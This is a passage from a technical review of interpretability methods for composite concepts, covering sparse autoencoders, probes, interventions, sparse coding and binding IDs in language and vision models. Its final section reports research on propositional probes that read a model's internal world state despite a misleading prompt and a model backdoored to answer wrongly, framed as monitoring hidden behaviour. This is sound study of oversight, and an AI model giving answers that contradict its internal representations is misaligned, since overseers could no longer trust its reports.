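- **Interference.** The directions overlap, so adding "yellow" could push some "shovel" latents below their thresholds. The researchers simulated this by adding random mixtures of up to 2,000 latent directions to the activation for the bare noun. In Gemma, mixtures with positive weights caused comparable losses in early and middle layers, but they didn't reproduce the increase with depth. The mixtures were as long as the original activation, which is probably a much larger change than an adjective causes.
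- **Absorption.** A specific latent could silence a general one, as "short" did with "starts with S". The researchers doubt that this is the main cause, because Matryoshka SAEs, which reduce absorption, showed similar losses. But the Gemma SAEs were all Matryoshka SAEs and the others belonged to different models, so the study has no comparison of the two types on the same activations.
- **Latents without a simple description.** A language model wrote a description of each latent and then used it to predict where the latent would be active. The predictions were slightly worse for lost latents than for surviving ones. The difference is small, and the researchers treat it as weak evidence.

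Alternatively, some of the lost latents may have had nothing to do with shovels. The noun directly follows "a" in "This is a shovel" but not in "This is a yellow shovel", so a latent for nouns that directly follow an article should switch off in the second sentence. This would fit the finding that the first adjective causes the largest loss. One could test it by inserting a word that adds almost no property, as in "This is a certain shovel", and subtracting the resulting loss.

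To check that SAEs can pass the test, Bolik and colleagues trained some on artificial activations that were sums of known features. With enough latents, the set of latents active for two features together closely matched the union of the sets for each one. So SAEs can preserve parts when an activation is the sum of its parts. But the artificial features occurred independently, and absorption happens only when features depend on each other. We therefore can't tell from this result whether the losses in real models come from the model or the SAE.

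The same study also compared latents with human judgments of typicality, such as that a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin. It ranked the members of each category by how many active latents they shared with the category's name. These rankings barely correlated with people's rankings. Ranking by the cosine similarity of the original activations did no better, so the SAEs alone don't explain the mismatch. As with the pet fish, a network can put things into the right category without matching people's judgments of which examples are typical.

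### Facts in two steps

Some composite concepts describe a thing that also has a simpler name. For example, "the birth year of the author of *The Boy in the Striped Pyjamas*" refers to 1971. A model could find this in two steps, first getting the author *f*(*x*), John Boyne, from the book *x*, and then getting his birth year, *g*(*f*(*x*)). Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, asked whether models compute *f*(*x*) as an intermediate step or go directly from the book to the year.

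They used 18 tasks of this form, including finding a word's opposite and then translating it, finding the birth year of a film's director, and adding 10 to a number and then doubling the result. Each prompt gave ten examples of inputs and final answers, followed by a new input. The models often failed even when they could do both steps separately. On a sample of four tasks, the 1-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 failed in 72 percent of such cases, and the 405-billion-parameter version failed in 39 percent. OpenAI's o4-mini, which reasons in text before answering, failed in 18 percent.

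To look for the intermediate answer, the researchers used the logit lens. This method multiplies an activation from the middle of the network by the matrix that the model normally uses at the end to score possible next tokens. The intermediate answer's score is 1 divided by its rank among all tokens, so "authentic" scores 1 if it ranks first and 1/2 if it ranks second. The researchers recorded the intermediate answer's highest score across layers, only for cases where the model could do both steps.

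When Llama 3 3B translated the opposite of a word into Spanish, the English opposite showed up clearly before the Spanish word. When it gave the birth year of a film's director, the director's name never appeared, even though the answers were correct. Adding 10 and doubling showed a different pattern from adding 100 and doubling, although the two tasks have the same structure. 82 percent of cases were clear-cut, scoring either below 0.1 or at least 0.5. Whether the intermediate answer appeared had little to do with the model's accuracy on a task.

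The researchers could predict the pattern from the model's vocabulary vectors. A language model has one vector for each token as an input, its embedding, and one for each token as an output, its unembedding. For each task, they looked for a single vector *t* that leads from the input to the final answer:

$$\text{unembedding of } g(f(x)) \approx \text{embedding of } x + t$$

Khandelwal and Pavlick fitted *t* on 100 examples and measured how well it predicted the rest. The better it predicted them, the less the intermediate answer tended to appear. This measure accounted for 65 percent of the variation between tasks in Llama 3 3B, and for 66 percent on average across five models. A model has less need to work through the steps if the whole task amounts to adding one vector. They suggest that a task the model represents this well after training serves as a basic operation, even if people would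 describe it as a combination of two.

The evidence for this explanation is limited. Only 12 of the 18 tasks had enough correct answers to include, and three of them begin with the same step, finding an opposite. The share of explained variation fell to 30 percent with a different method of decoding the activations. The analysis also represented every answer by its first token. Llama 3 splits a year like 1942 into "194" and "2", so the first token gives only the decade. A model could guess a director's birth decade from the period of the film, without identifying the director.

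The logit lens can also miss an intermediate answer that the model stores in a form unlike its output vocabulary. "Direct" therefore means only that these methods did not detect an intermediate step. A probe trained on directors' names might still find such a step, and researchers would then have to test whether the model uses it.

### Erasing and swapping

In *Amnesic Probing* (2021), Yanai Elazar and colleagues tested for use by erasure. They trained a linear probe for a property and removed the probe's direction from every activation:

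$$x' = x - (w \cdot x)\,w$$

where *w* has length 1. They then trained a new probe on what remained, removed its direction too, and continued until no linear probe did better than always guessing the most common label. Finally, they measured how much worse the model became at its normal task, compared with removing the same number of random directions. In the language model BERT, the accuracy of a probe did not predict how much the model suffered when they erased the property.

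Erasing a composite concept this way can damage its parts. In the earlier example with noise, "yellow" adds 1 to the first coordinate, "shovel" adds 1 to the second, and the two together also add 0.2 to the third. A probe for "yellow shovel" may use the sum of the first two coordinates. Removing that direction turns a yellow shovel from (1, 1, 0.2) into (0, 0, 0.2), which erases both parts and leaves the interaction term. It also turns a yellow bucket from (1, 0, 0) into (0.5, −0.5, 0), which makes the bucket half as yellow. If the model stops mentioning yellow shovels after this erasure, the experiment doesn't show that it used the combination.

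In an interchange intervention, researchers replace part of one activation with the corresponding part from another input instead of erasing it. Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed the method in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021). If *P* projects activations onto the subspace that supposedly holds a variable, the new activation is

$$x' = x_{\text{base}} + P\,(x_{\text{source}} - x_{\text{base}})$$

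Suppose the base input describes a red bucket and the source input a yellow shovel. If the model stores colour in its own subspace, replacing the base input's values in that subspace with the source's should make the model continue as if the input described a yellow bucket. If each pair of colour and object has its own direction at right angles to the others, no subspace can produce this result. The method can therefore distinguish reusable parts from stored wholes and test whether later layers use those parts.

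The result depends on how the researcher finds the subspace. An optimiser searching for a subspace that produces the desired answers may find one that changes the output through a route the model doesn't normally use. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025), Denis Sutter and colleagues prove that if the search can use arbitrary nonlinear functions instead of subspaces, then under mild assumptions it can match any network to any algorithm. The lookup table in Andreas's measure has the same problem.

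Khandelwal and Pavlick used a simpler swap that replaced a whole activation. They paired tasks with the same first step, such as translating a word's opposite into Spanish or into German. They ran the German task on one word, copied the activation in which the English opposite was most visible, and put it into a run of the Spanish task on another word. If the activation carries only the opposite, the model should then give the Spanish translation of the first word's opposite.

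The score of the original Spanish answer fell by 0.95, and the score of the expected new answer rose by 0.20, so the copied activation affected the model's answer through the intermediate word. But the score of the German translation of the new opposite also rose, by 0.24, so the activation also carried either the German answer or the instruction to translate into German. The effects were smaller in tasks about companies. In the arithmetic tasks, the swap mostly transferred the final answer. When the intermediate answer was not visible, the effects differed clearly, which supports the distinction between two ways of solving the tasks.

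### Changing only the interaction term

None of these interventions isolates the interaction term *I*. To do that, one would estimate it from the four group averages and subtract it from activations that contain both parts:

$$x' = x - I$$

In the example, this turns (1, 1, 0.2) into (1, 1, 0), which removes the extra component and leaves both parts at full strength. If *I* also points partly along "yellow" or "shovel", subtracting it would weaken that part too, so one should first remove the overlap from *I*. Probes for the two parts can confirm that their readings haven't changed.

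The intervention needs at least two controls. Subtracting a random vector of the same length shows how much damage comes from merely disturbing the activation. Balancing the four groups for correlated properties, such as being a toy, reduces the risk that *I* represents one of those properties instead of the combination.

If the model's behaviour changes more than in the controls, the model was using the interaction term. If it doesn't change, the model may still combine the parts in a later layer. For example, a neuron that computes ReLU(*x* + *y* − 1) from the first two coordinates outputs 1 for a yellow shovel both before and after the subtraction, while a neuron whose only input is the third coordinate would output 0 afterwards. Ruling out neurons that recombine the parts would require repeating the intervention at every layer up to the output.

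None of the studies in this section tried this. In the closest experiment from earlier sections, on the word "short", Chanin and colleagues removed only the part of a latent that lay outside the general "starts with S" direction. But that latent concerned a word and its first letter, not a combination of two independent parts.

Marks's statements about cities would be a good first test, because the two accounts of his results predict different effects from subtracting an interaction term. A model needs the combination of "Oslo is in Venezuela" and "not" to judge the negated statement, so subtracting that interaction term should make its judgments of truth worse, unless it can recompute the combination later. If the interaction term for "Alice" and "not" is only a by-product, subtracting it should change the output no more than subtracting a random vector does.

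## Do the methods recognise combinations absent from their training data?

A probe or dictionary can work on every combination of concepts in its training data and still fail on a new one. The held-out-combination test checks for this by reserving some pairings of known concepts for testing. It normally measures whether a method still recognises the parts, such as "yellow" in a yellow shovel when no yellow shovel appeared in training. Nobody can train a probe for "yellow shovel" itself on such data, because there are no positive examples. But if a method detects both parts reliably, it can be used to detect the whole by requiring both readings to be high.

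### Training on two pairs and testing on a third

Suppose a network represents three factors along perpendicular directions, each with strength 1 when present and 0 when absent. The training inputs contain either factors 1 and 2 or factors 2 and 3, and the test inputs contain factors 1 and 3. For example, the training pictures might show yellow shovels in sheds and red shovels on beaches, and the test pictures yellow buckets on beaches. The table gives the scores of three possible probes for factor 1 ("yellow"):

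| Input | Factor 1 | Factor 1 − factor 3 | Factor 2 − factor 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training: 1 and 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Training: 2 and 3 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Test: 1 and 3 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

Each probe makes no training errors when its threshold is halfway between its two training scores. The difference of means produces the probe in the middle column, whose test score lies exactly on the threshold. The last probe ignores "yellow". It tracks "shovel" and subtracts "beach", so it fails when a yellow object appears on a beach.

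*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) describes this shortcut. When factor 1 always occurs with factor 2 in training, a probe can do well by tracking factor 2. In this example the probe also has to subtract factor 3, because every training input contains factor 2. More pictures of the same two kinds wouldn't reveal the problem, but pictures of red shovels in sheds would rule out the last probe, because it would call them yellow.

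### Three factors in two dimensions

In that example a correct probe exists, though training may not find it. With superposition, a correct linear probe may not exist. Barin-Pacela and colleagues analyse three factors stored in two dimensions, with at most two active at once and strengths between 0 and 1. The probe must detect whether the strength of factor 1 exceeds 0.5.

In their setup the direction for factor 1 is twice as long as the others. If the three directions are 120 degrees apart, they are

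$$a_1 = (2,\ 0) \qquad a_2 = (-0.5,\ 0.87) \qquad a_3 = (-0.5,\ -0.87)$$

To be accurate on the training pairs, the probe has to ignore factor 2, which varies independently of factor 1. In a plane, only one direction is perpendicular to $a_2$, and it gives the reading

$$\hat{z}_1 = z_1 - \tfrac{1}{2} z_3$$

This is harmless in training, where factor 3 is present only when factor 1 is absent and the reading should be low anyway. On the new pair, the probe misses half of the inputs in which factor 1 exceeds 0.5. If the strengths are evenly distributed, accuracy drops from 100 to 75 percent. All the errors are misses, which would be dangerous if a safety monitor had to catch factor 1. A probe that ignored factor 3 would fail on the first training pair.

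A nonlinear method can solve the problem if it uses the three directions and the fact that at most two factors are active. Each pair of factors produces activations in its own third of the plane, so an activation's position shows which pair is active. For example, the activation (1.2, −0.69) lies between the directions for factors 1 and 3. Solving for their strengths gives 0.8 for both, while the linear probe estimates factor 1 at 0.4 and misses it.

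### Stored linearly but not readable linearly

Garg and colleagues distinguish linear representation from linear accessibility. In a linear representation, features are encoded as a weighted sum of directions. Linear accessibility requires that each feature have a probe vector that estimates the feature's strength to within ε on every allowed input. The three factors in the plane have a linear representation but are not linearly accessible.

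For *m* features of which at most *k* are active at once, the numbers of dimensions grow as follows:

| Decoding | Dimensions |
|---|---|
| Nonlinear, sufficient | *k* log(*m*/*k*) |
| Linear, necessary | (*k*²/log *k*) log(*m*/*k*) |
| Linear, sufficient | *k*² log *m* |

Each expression has an unknown constant in front of it, and for linear decoding that constant depends on ε.

The *k*² arises because interference from the active features adds up. With *k* active features, the total interference stays below ε if each feature contributes less than ε/*k*. Random directions overlap this little once the number of dimensions reaches about (*k*/ε)² log *m*, and Garg and colleagues prove that no arrangement does much better. If there are too few dimensions, some probe vector overlaps by more than ε/*k* with at least 2*k* other features' directions. At least *k* of those overlaps have the same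 sign, so an input with exactly those *k* features produces a reading off by more than ε, although the probe's own feature is absent. Adding an offset and an activation function such as ReLU to the probe doesn't avoid this problem.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues estimate how many dimensions are needed to decode a million concepts when 100 are active at once. The nonlinear formula gives 100 × ln(10,000), or about 920 dimensions. The linear lower bound is 10,000/ln(100) × ln(10,000), or about 20,000. They compare these figures with a typical activation of 4,096 dimensions, which would be enough for nonlinear decoding but far too few for linear decoding.

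But both figures depend on setting the unknown constants to one. In the researchers' simulations, nonlinear recovery needed about twice as many dimensions as the formula gives, which would raise 920 to about 1,840. There is no such estimate for the linear case, so we can't conclude from the figure of 20,000 that 4,096 dimensions are too few.

The linear bound also covers the worst combination of features, and typical combinations are much easier. With random directions in 4,096 dimensions and 100 features at strength 1, the interference in one reading has a standard deviation of about 0.16. A probe with a threshold of 0.5 would be wrong about once in 1,500 readings. It would do extremely well on ordinary test data, even though it would fail on some combinations. Reading all million features this way would produce nearly 700 false alarms per input, compared with 100 features actually present.

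### Sparse coding for each input

Sparse autoencoders already decode nonlinearly, but their encoders do it in a single step, with weights fitted to the training data. Barin-Pacela and colleagues compare them with classical sparse coding, which searches for the best code separately for each activation *x*. Given a dictionary *W*, it minimises

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert x - Wf \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert f \rVert_1$$

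where *f* lists the activity of each latent. This is essentially the SAE's loss for one activation. The researchers solve it with an algorithm called FISTA:

1. Start with every latent at zero.
2. Compare the reconstruction with the activation, and change each latent's activity in the direction that reduces the error.
3. Move every activity a fixed amount towards zero, and stop at zero.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, with some momentum from earlier rounds, until the code stops changing. This typically takes 100 to 300 rounds.

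The repetition lets latents compete. If the directions for "shovel" and "spade" have a cosine similarity of 0.6 and only "shovel" is present, the first round activates both latents. The "spade" latent then falls back to zero once the "shovel" latent accounts for the activation. This competition does not depend on which concepts occurred together in training.

FISTA still needs a dictionary. The researchers either gave it the true one, which they call the oracle, or learned one by alternating between finding codes for the training activations and adjusting the dictionary to reduce the reconstruction error.

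They tested the methods on artificial activations with 50 to 10,000 concepts, ten of which were active at once. Every concept could occur in training, but concept 1 occurred only with concepts from the first half of the list. In the test, concept 1 was always active and the other nine active concepts came from the second half. A classifier then predicted from each method's codes whether concept 1 was stronger than 0.5, which was true of half the test inputs.

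| Method | Accuracy on new combinations |
|---|---|
| Sparse coding, true dictionary | about 0.97 at every size |
| Sparse coding, learned dictionary | 0.92 with up to 500 concepts |
| Linear probe | 0.83 with up to 500 concepts |

SAE codes had no consistent advantage over the original activations. Learned sparse coding did worse than the linear probe beyond 500 concepts, although the paper's conclusion gives the limit as 1,000. The oracle result shows that the information was still there, so learned sparse coding must have failed because its dictionary was wrong.

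More training data helped sparse coding but not the SAEs. With 100 concepts in 47 dimensions, increasing the training activations from 100 to 1,000 raised the average correlation between sparse coding's learned codes and the true concepts from 0.5 to about 0.98. Sparse coding's accuracy on new combinations was then 0.88, compared with 0.68 for the linear probe. The correlation for the SAEs' codes never rose much above 0.45, even with 100,000 activations.

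### Is the encoder or the dictionary to blame?

An SAE can fail because its encoder activates the wrong latents or because its dictionary contains the wrong directions. To separate these causes, Barin-Pacela and colleagues froze the dictionaries of trained SAEs and replaced the encoders with FISTA. The correlation with the true concepts generally stayed between 0.15 and 0.4. Sparse coding with its own learned dictionary reached 0.75 to 0.95 in the cases where dictionary learning worked.

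A warm start, in which FISTA begins from the SAE's code instead of from zero, gave the same results. The problem has a single best solution, which FISTA reaches from any starting point if it runs long enough. The matching results therefore confirm that FISTA had run long enough, but they add no evidence against the dictionary.

Comparing the learned directions directly with the true ones is more informative. With 5,000 concepts, the dictionaries learned by SAEs and sparse coding had average cosine similarities of only about 0.2 to 0.35 with the true directions. The researchers conclude that the dictionary is the limiting factor, and the evidence for this is strong at this scale. The encoders also did badly. When ten concepts were present, one type of SAE activated about 120 latents per input, of which only about one was correct.

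At smaller scale, more of the failure may come from the encoder. With 100 concepts, a TopK SAE learned a good dictionary (average cosine similarity 0.93). FISTA's codes for new combinations, computed with that dictionary, had a correlation of 0.87 with the true concepts. The TopK SAE's own codes levelled off at around 0.35 to 0.45 in the experiment on training data, which also had 100 concepts. If the two runs are comparable, replacing the encoder made a large difference.

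An experiment with the three factors also points to the encoder as the source of the problem. An SAE whose encoder had an extra layer recovered the factors almost perfectly on the training pairs. But when factors 1 and 3 appeared together, a combination absent from training, it interpreted the activation as one of the training pairs. A more powerful encoder can therefore learn the training combinations better without learning to handle a new one.

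SAE dictionaries can still save time as a starting point for sparse coding. With 100 concepts, sparse coding reached a correlation of 0.94 after five rounds of dictionary learning when it started from the TopK dictionary, compared with about 50 rounds from a random start. With 5,000 concepts or more, neither starting point led to a good dictionary.

### No comparable test for text

Barin-Pacela and colleagues also applied the methods to real language models. On eight text-classification tasks, such as identifying a text's topic or language, they trained the same kind of classifier on each method's output. The average accuracies for Gemma-2-2B were:

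| Method | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Learned sparse coding | 95.79 |
| Linear probe on the activations | 95.62 |
| TopK SAE | 94.63 |

Sparse coding beat the SAE on all eight tasks and the probe on six. Its advantage over the SAE is clear, but its lead over the probe was only 0.17 percentage points, with three training runs each, which is too small to matter in practice. In the much smaller Pythia-70M, sparse coding led by the same margin, and the SAE and the probe tied. The researchers trained the Pythia dictionaries on only 50,000 tokens, while Bricken and colleagues used 8 billion activations, so the comparison may not hold for normally trained SAEs.

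More importantly, these tasks don't test new combinations. The researchers acknowledge this and explain that no public benchmark withholds known combinations of concepts in natural text.

No later study seems to have tested these methods on combinations absent from their training data. *Geo-Spatial Concept Probing of Large Language Models* (2026) comes closest. It probes language models with questions that join geographic concepts by "and", and tests the probes on facts and regions held out from training. This shows whether a probe transfers to new places, but the same pair of concepts can still occur in both the training and test data.

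A simple benchmark could combine languages with topics. A probe for French could be trained on recipes in French and statutes in English, among other texts, and then tested on statutes in French. For an SAE, statutes in French would have to be withheld from the training data of both the SAE and the classifier that reads its codes. This rules out most public SAEs, because their training text probably includes such combinations. The language model will usually have been trained on statutes in French as well, so the benchmark would test whether the probe or dictionary generalises, not whether the model does.

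### Varied combinations in vision

Withholding combinations is easier with images, because researchers can generate the images themselves. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, used pairs of concepts such as colour and shape. They trained on images in which each colour appeared with a fixed number of shapes, and each shape with the same number of colours, then tested on the remaining combinations. They trained some image classifiers from scratch, so in those cases the test combinations were new to the whole network.

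These classifiers handled new combinations better when trained on more colours, shapes and combinations, but not when trained on more images of the same combinations. With little variety, the networks relied on spurious features. With more, they learned features that distinguished the concepts but did not combine by addition. An image's representation became roughly the sum of a vector for its colour and one for its shape only when variety was high. The researchers deliberately made the test easy, for example by choosing the version of each network that scored best on the test combinations, so the failures are more convincing than the successes.

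They also prove that if the representation is additive, two combinations per value are enough to generalise perfectly. With 100 colours and 100 shapes, that is 200 of the 10,000 combinations. One can see why such a small sample might suffice from the interaction term, which is zero in an additive representation:

$$\text{blue circle} = \text{blue square} - \text{red square} + \text{red circle}$$

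The three combinations on the right determine the one on the left. This argument requires the training combinations to be connected through shared colours or shapes. If red and blue occur only with circles and squares, while black and white occur only with triangles and stars, the training data don't determine how a red triangle should look relative to the rest.

Real data is much less varied than these designs. Uselis and colleagues examined LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million captioned images, and found that most pairings of common adjectives and nouns never occurred. They also trained classifiers on the activations of networks that had been trained on large image collections, including CLIP and DINO. The classifiers did better than chance, but not perfectly, on combinations withheld from their training, although the networks themselves may have seen those combinations.

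### Must the parts be additive and perpendicular?

*Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, the follow-up by Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), derives what a representation must look like if classifiers trained on it succeed on unseen combinations. The proof covers yes-or-no concepts and linear classifiers trained by gradient descent. It assumes that classifiers trained on any suitable selection of combinations get all the others right, and that they assign the same probabilities whichever selection they were trained on. The representation must then be a sum of one vector per concept, with perpendicular directions for different concepts. Conversely, a representation with this structure satisfies both assumptions.

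The demand for identical probabilities is strict, and the researchers call it an idealisation. But the angles matter in practice too, because they affect which probe training finds. Suppose "yellow" and "shovel" are directions of length 1 with a cosine similarity of −0.6. A researcher trains a probe for "yellow" on red buckets, yellow buckets and red shovels. A logistic probe trained for long enough settles on the "yellow" direction itself, with these scores:

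| Object | Score for "yellow" |
|---|---|
| Red bucket | 0 |
| Yellow bucket | 1 |
| Red shovel | −0.6 |
| Yellow shovel (new) | 0.4 |

The yellow shovel scores below the threshold of 0.5, so the probe misses it, even though the representation is perfectly additive. A probe vector perpendicular to "shovel" would have worked, but nothing in the training data favours such a vector, because the red shovels already score well below the threshold.

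Uselis and colleagues measured how much of the variation in real networks' activations a sum of one vector per concept could explain, counting only variation along the directions their probes used. Sums explained about 40 to 60 percent, compared with 12 to 42 percent for a random baseline. Directions for different concepts had an average similarity of about 0.1, compared with 0.32 in an untrained network. They then trained probes on 10 percent of the combinations and tested them on others. The better these sums explained a network's activations, the more accurate its probes tended to be. This fits the theory, but better-trained networks may do well on both measures for other reasons.

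### The part of the activation that probes ignore

Uselis and colleagues counted only the directions that their probes used, which left out any variation unrelated to the labelled concepts. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) included this variation in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* They generated drawings of four people and two animals and recorded the activations of DINOv3, a vision network from Meta. Linear probes explained 82 to 88 percent of the variation in the figures' positions, depending on how the researchers summarised each image. The positions, however, explained only 18 to 28 percent of the variation in the activations.

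A probe can be accurate even when most of the activation varies for other reasons. In training, it only has to cancel out the other variation present in the training data. Kutluozen and colleagues trained probes on drawings in one visual style and tested them on drawings in another. The two styles had the same possible layouts, but the probes had never been trained on those layouts in the second style. The average correlation between predicted and actual positions fell from 0.91 to 0.65. In an untrained network, it fell from 0.51 to 0.23.

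The predictions were also on the wrong scale. After the researchers rescaled them using half of the drawings in the new style, the predictions explained 16 percent of the variation in positions for transfer in one direction and 31 percent in the other. A detector with this problem might still rank inputs usefully, but its old threshold could be badly wrong.

### Building new combinations instead of detecting them

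Researchers can also test whether a network accepts an activation they have assembled from parts. *Supervised sparse auto-encoders for interpretable and compositional representations* describes such a test on Stable Diffusion 3.5, a text-to-image model. The network converts a prompt into an embedding of about 1.3 million numbers, which then guides image generation.

The *Supervised sparse auto-encoders for interpretable and compositional representations* method assigns each labelled concept, such as "blond hair" or "on horseback", its own block of ten latents. Training finds one set of values for each block, which all prompts with that concept share, and sets the block to zero for all other prompts. It also finds a decoder *W* that reconstructs the prompt's embedding *x* from the blocks *y*:

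$$x \approx W\,\mathrm{ReLU}(y)$$

The method uses no encoder or sparsity penalty because the labels already determine which latents are active. A researcher can create a new combination by filling in the blocks for its parts.

The researchers trained this model on about 1,500 prompts in which some concepts never appeared together. For certain scenes, the training prompts included no one with both blond hair and blue eyes. The researchers took prompts that placed a brown-haired girl with blue eyes in those scenes, replaced the block for brown hair with the one for blond hair, and generated images. The hair colour changed correctly in all of the more than 50 images they examined, though other parts of the image sometimes changed too.

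The researchers concede that hair colour may be an easy case. The embedding has a separate vector for each token, and both published examples mention hair colour at the same position in the prompt. The swap may therefore do little more than replace one word. A fairer test would vary the wording and position of the concepts.

The method adds the blocks within each embedding, so it can't produce an interaction term. The images therefore show that Stable Diffusion can draw blond hair with blue eyes without one, which is unsurprising because the two attributes are independent. "Fake gun" would be harder, because a block for "fake" trained on passports might not work on guns.

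## Can relations and whole propositions be read from activations?

A list of active concepts can't distinguish "Anna owes Ben money" from "Ben owes Anna money". A method must also identify which name goes with which role, and how it can do so depends on how the network stores the pairing.

### Duplicate features and hidden ones

In *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, Wattenberg and Viégas review the mechanisms that a network might use. The simplest one keeps the pairing inside a single activation by applying a different matrix to each role:

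$$r = Ax + By$$

Suppose "Anna" is (1, 0, 0, 0) and "Ben" is (0, 1, 0, 0). Matrix *A* leaves the debtor's vector unchanged, and matrix *B* moves the creditor's first two numbers to the last two places. Adding the results gives (1, 0, 0, 1) for "Anna owes Ben" and (0, 1, 1, 0) for "Ben owes Anna". Language models could plausibly do this, because attention layers multiply information by a matrix when copying it between tokens.

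An SAE trained on such activations would probably learn four latents, one for each name in each role. Two of them would activate only on texts that mention Anna, so someone labeling the latents from those texts might call both "Anna". Wattenberg and Viégas call such duplicates echo features. The dictionary would contain the relation, but a reader couldn't tell from the labels.

Echo features could also explain why the best direction for detecting a concept sometimes works poorly for changing the model's behaviour. Suppose each token's activation holds its own content plus a copy of the previous token's content transformed by *A*. If *v* is the direction for "toxic", the copy lies along *Av*. A probe trained on the harmless last word of each prompt finds only *Av*. Removing *Av* everywhere leaves *v*, which represents the current word's toxicity and may matter more for what the model writes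 next. This example is hypothetical, as is most of the paper's analysis.

If the network binds features by multiplying them, as in Smolensky's tensor products, every pair of features can have its own direction. A thousand features then give a million possible pairs, most of them too rare for an SAE to learn. Wattenberg and Viégas suggest that "inspiring architecture" may be such a pair. They use the term "dark matter" for structure that the usual methods miss.

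A network could also spread a relation over several tokens. One token could store the position of the other, called a pointer, or both could store the same identifier, as linked records in a database do. No single activation contains the relation, so a method that examines one activation at a time can't find it. The identifiers may look like noise, because they don't represent anything in the text and only matter when they match.

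### Binding IDs

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, found evidence that language models use such identifiers. They gave Meta's LLaMA-30B short texts that put Alice in the French capital and Bob in the Thai one, and asked which city each of them lives in. They proposed that the activation at each name or country is a sum of two vectors:

$$Z_{\text{name}} = f(\text{name}) + b(k) \qquad Z_{\text{country}} = g(\text{country}) + c(k)$$

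The vectors *f* and *g* represent the word. The vectors *b* and *c* are binding IDs, which depend only on *k*, the pair's number. To answer a question about Bob, the model would select the country whose ID matches his.

If this is right, a country's activation should work in another text, as long as it has the same pair number. Feng and Steinhardt replaced one country's activations with those of a different country from another text. The model then answered as if the person lived in the new country, and its answers about the other pair stayed the same. They also altered the position information to make the two names appear to have swapped places. The answers hardly changed, so the model wasn't simply matching words by position.

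The most direct test changed only the IDs. Averaging over many texts makes the particular names and countries cancel, which leaves an estimate of the difference between the two binding vectors. Feng and Steinhardt used these differences to swap the IDs:

| IDs swapped | Accuracy for first person | Accuracy for second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Countries only | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Names only | 0.00 | 0.01 |
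| Both | 0.97 | 0.99 |

Swapping both sets of IDs restored the correct answers, and random vectors had almost no effect, so the near-zero accuracy is unlikely to mean that the intervention had simply broken the model. This is strong evidence that the model uses the IDs, at least in simple texts like these. The mechanism appeared in every sufficiently large model in two families, and binding vectors from one task also worked in other tasks. However, one question-answering task relied on a different mechanism.

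Matching binding IDs is hard for linear probes. Suppose the first pair's ID is +1 along some direction and the second pair's is −1. A name and a country belong together if their IDs are both +1 or both −1, which is the opposite of "exactly one is +1". If the two activations contain only these IDs and the words themselves, no linear probe that reads them side by side can detect a match. Multiplying the two IDs can, because the product is +1 for a match and −1 for a mismatch.

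### Propositional probes

Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, built a probe that does this multiplication. They used Tulu-2-13B, a fine-tuned version of Llama 2, and texts about two people, each with a name, a country, an occupation and a favourite food. The probe outputs a list of propositions such as "Carol lives in Italy":

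1. Four linear probes, one each for names, countries, occupations and foods, examine the activation at every token. Each reports its best-matching value, or nothing if no score exceeds a threshold.
2. A similarity measure compares the binding IDs of each country, occupation or food with those of each name.
3. The algorithm assigns each of these attributes to the name with the highest similarity.
4. The kind of attribute determines the relation. A country always gives "lives in", for example.

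Because of the last step, the method never detects the relation itself. If a text said that Carol had left Italy, the probe might still output "Carol lives in Italy". It also could not handle "Anna owes Ben money" without changes, because both parts are names and the output doesn't mark their roles. The researchers mention such roles as a topic for future work.

The similarity measure needs the subspace that holds the binding IDs. To find it, Feng and colleagues first moved the two names' binding vectors to their midpoint and did the same for the countries, so that the model could only guess who lived where. They then asked which small changes would restore the right answer. If *x* is a change to the names, *y* is a change to the countries and *F* is the average probability of the correct answer, the subspace comes from the matrix of second derivatives

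$$H = \frac{\partial^2 F}{\partial x\, \partial y}$$

This matrix has large values for pairs of changes that help only in combination, as matching IDs should. The strongest 50 of its 5,120 directions were enough to swap two people's attributes. They also worked for swaps involving a third person, although *H* was computed on texts about two people. Subspaces optimised on swaps between two people did not transfer to swaps between the second and third.

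The researchers trained the probes on template sentences and tested them on short stories that GPT-3.5 had written from the same facts, and on Spanish translations of those stories. The table compares the probes with the model's own answers to questions about each text. "Exact" is the share of texts for which the output contains all six correct propositions and no others. "Overlap" is the number of propositions in both the output and the correct list, divided by the number in either.

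| Texts | Answers, exact | Answers, overlap | Probes, exact | Probes, overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Templates | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Stories | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.55 | 0.90 |
| Spanish stories | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.26 | 0.78 |
| Templates, misleading prompt | 0.07 | 0.49 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Stories, misleading prompt | 0.04 | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.90 |
| Spanish stories, misleading prompt | 0.06 | 0.51 | 0.24 | 0.76 |
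| Spanish stories, backdoored model | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.68 |

An overlap of 0.33 is a useful baseline because a probe would get this score if it found every attribute but assigned them all to the same person. Three of its six propositions would be right, so its list and the correct list would share three of nine distinct propositions. The probes also scored 0.33 on the templates when a random subspace replaced the binding subspace. The rise from 0.33 to 0.99 therefore measures how well the method matches attributes to people once it has found them.

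Many of the remaining errors come from the individual probes. The food probe found the right set of foods in 85 percent of the stories and 58 percent of the Spanish ones. If the four probes made independent errors, all four would be right in about 68 percent of the stories. The final list was exactly right in 55 percent.

The misleading prompt was "Always answer the opposite", placed before the text. The backdoor came from fine-tuning the model to give wrong answers about Spanish texts. Feng and colleagues conclude that models often represent a text faithfully even when their answers do not reflect it. The results support this for these two attacks, which targeted how the model answers questions. A model told to answer the opposite may just be following instructions, so the prompt test is a weak imitation of a model that is hiding something.

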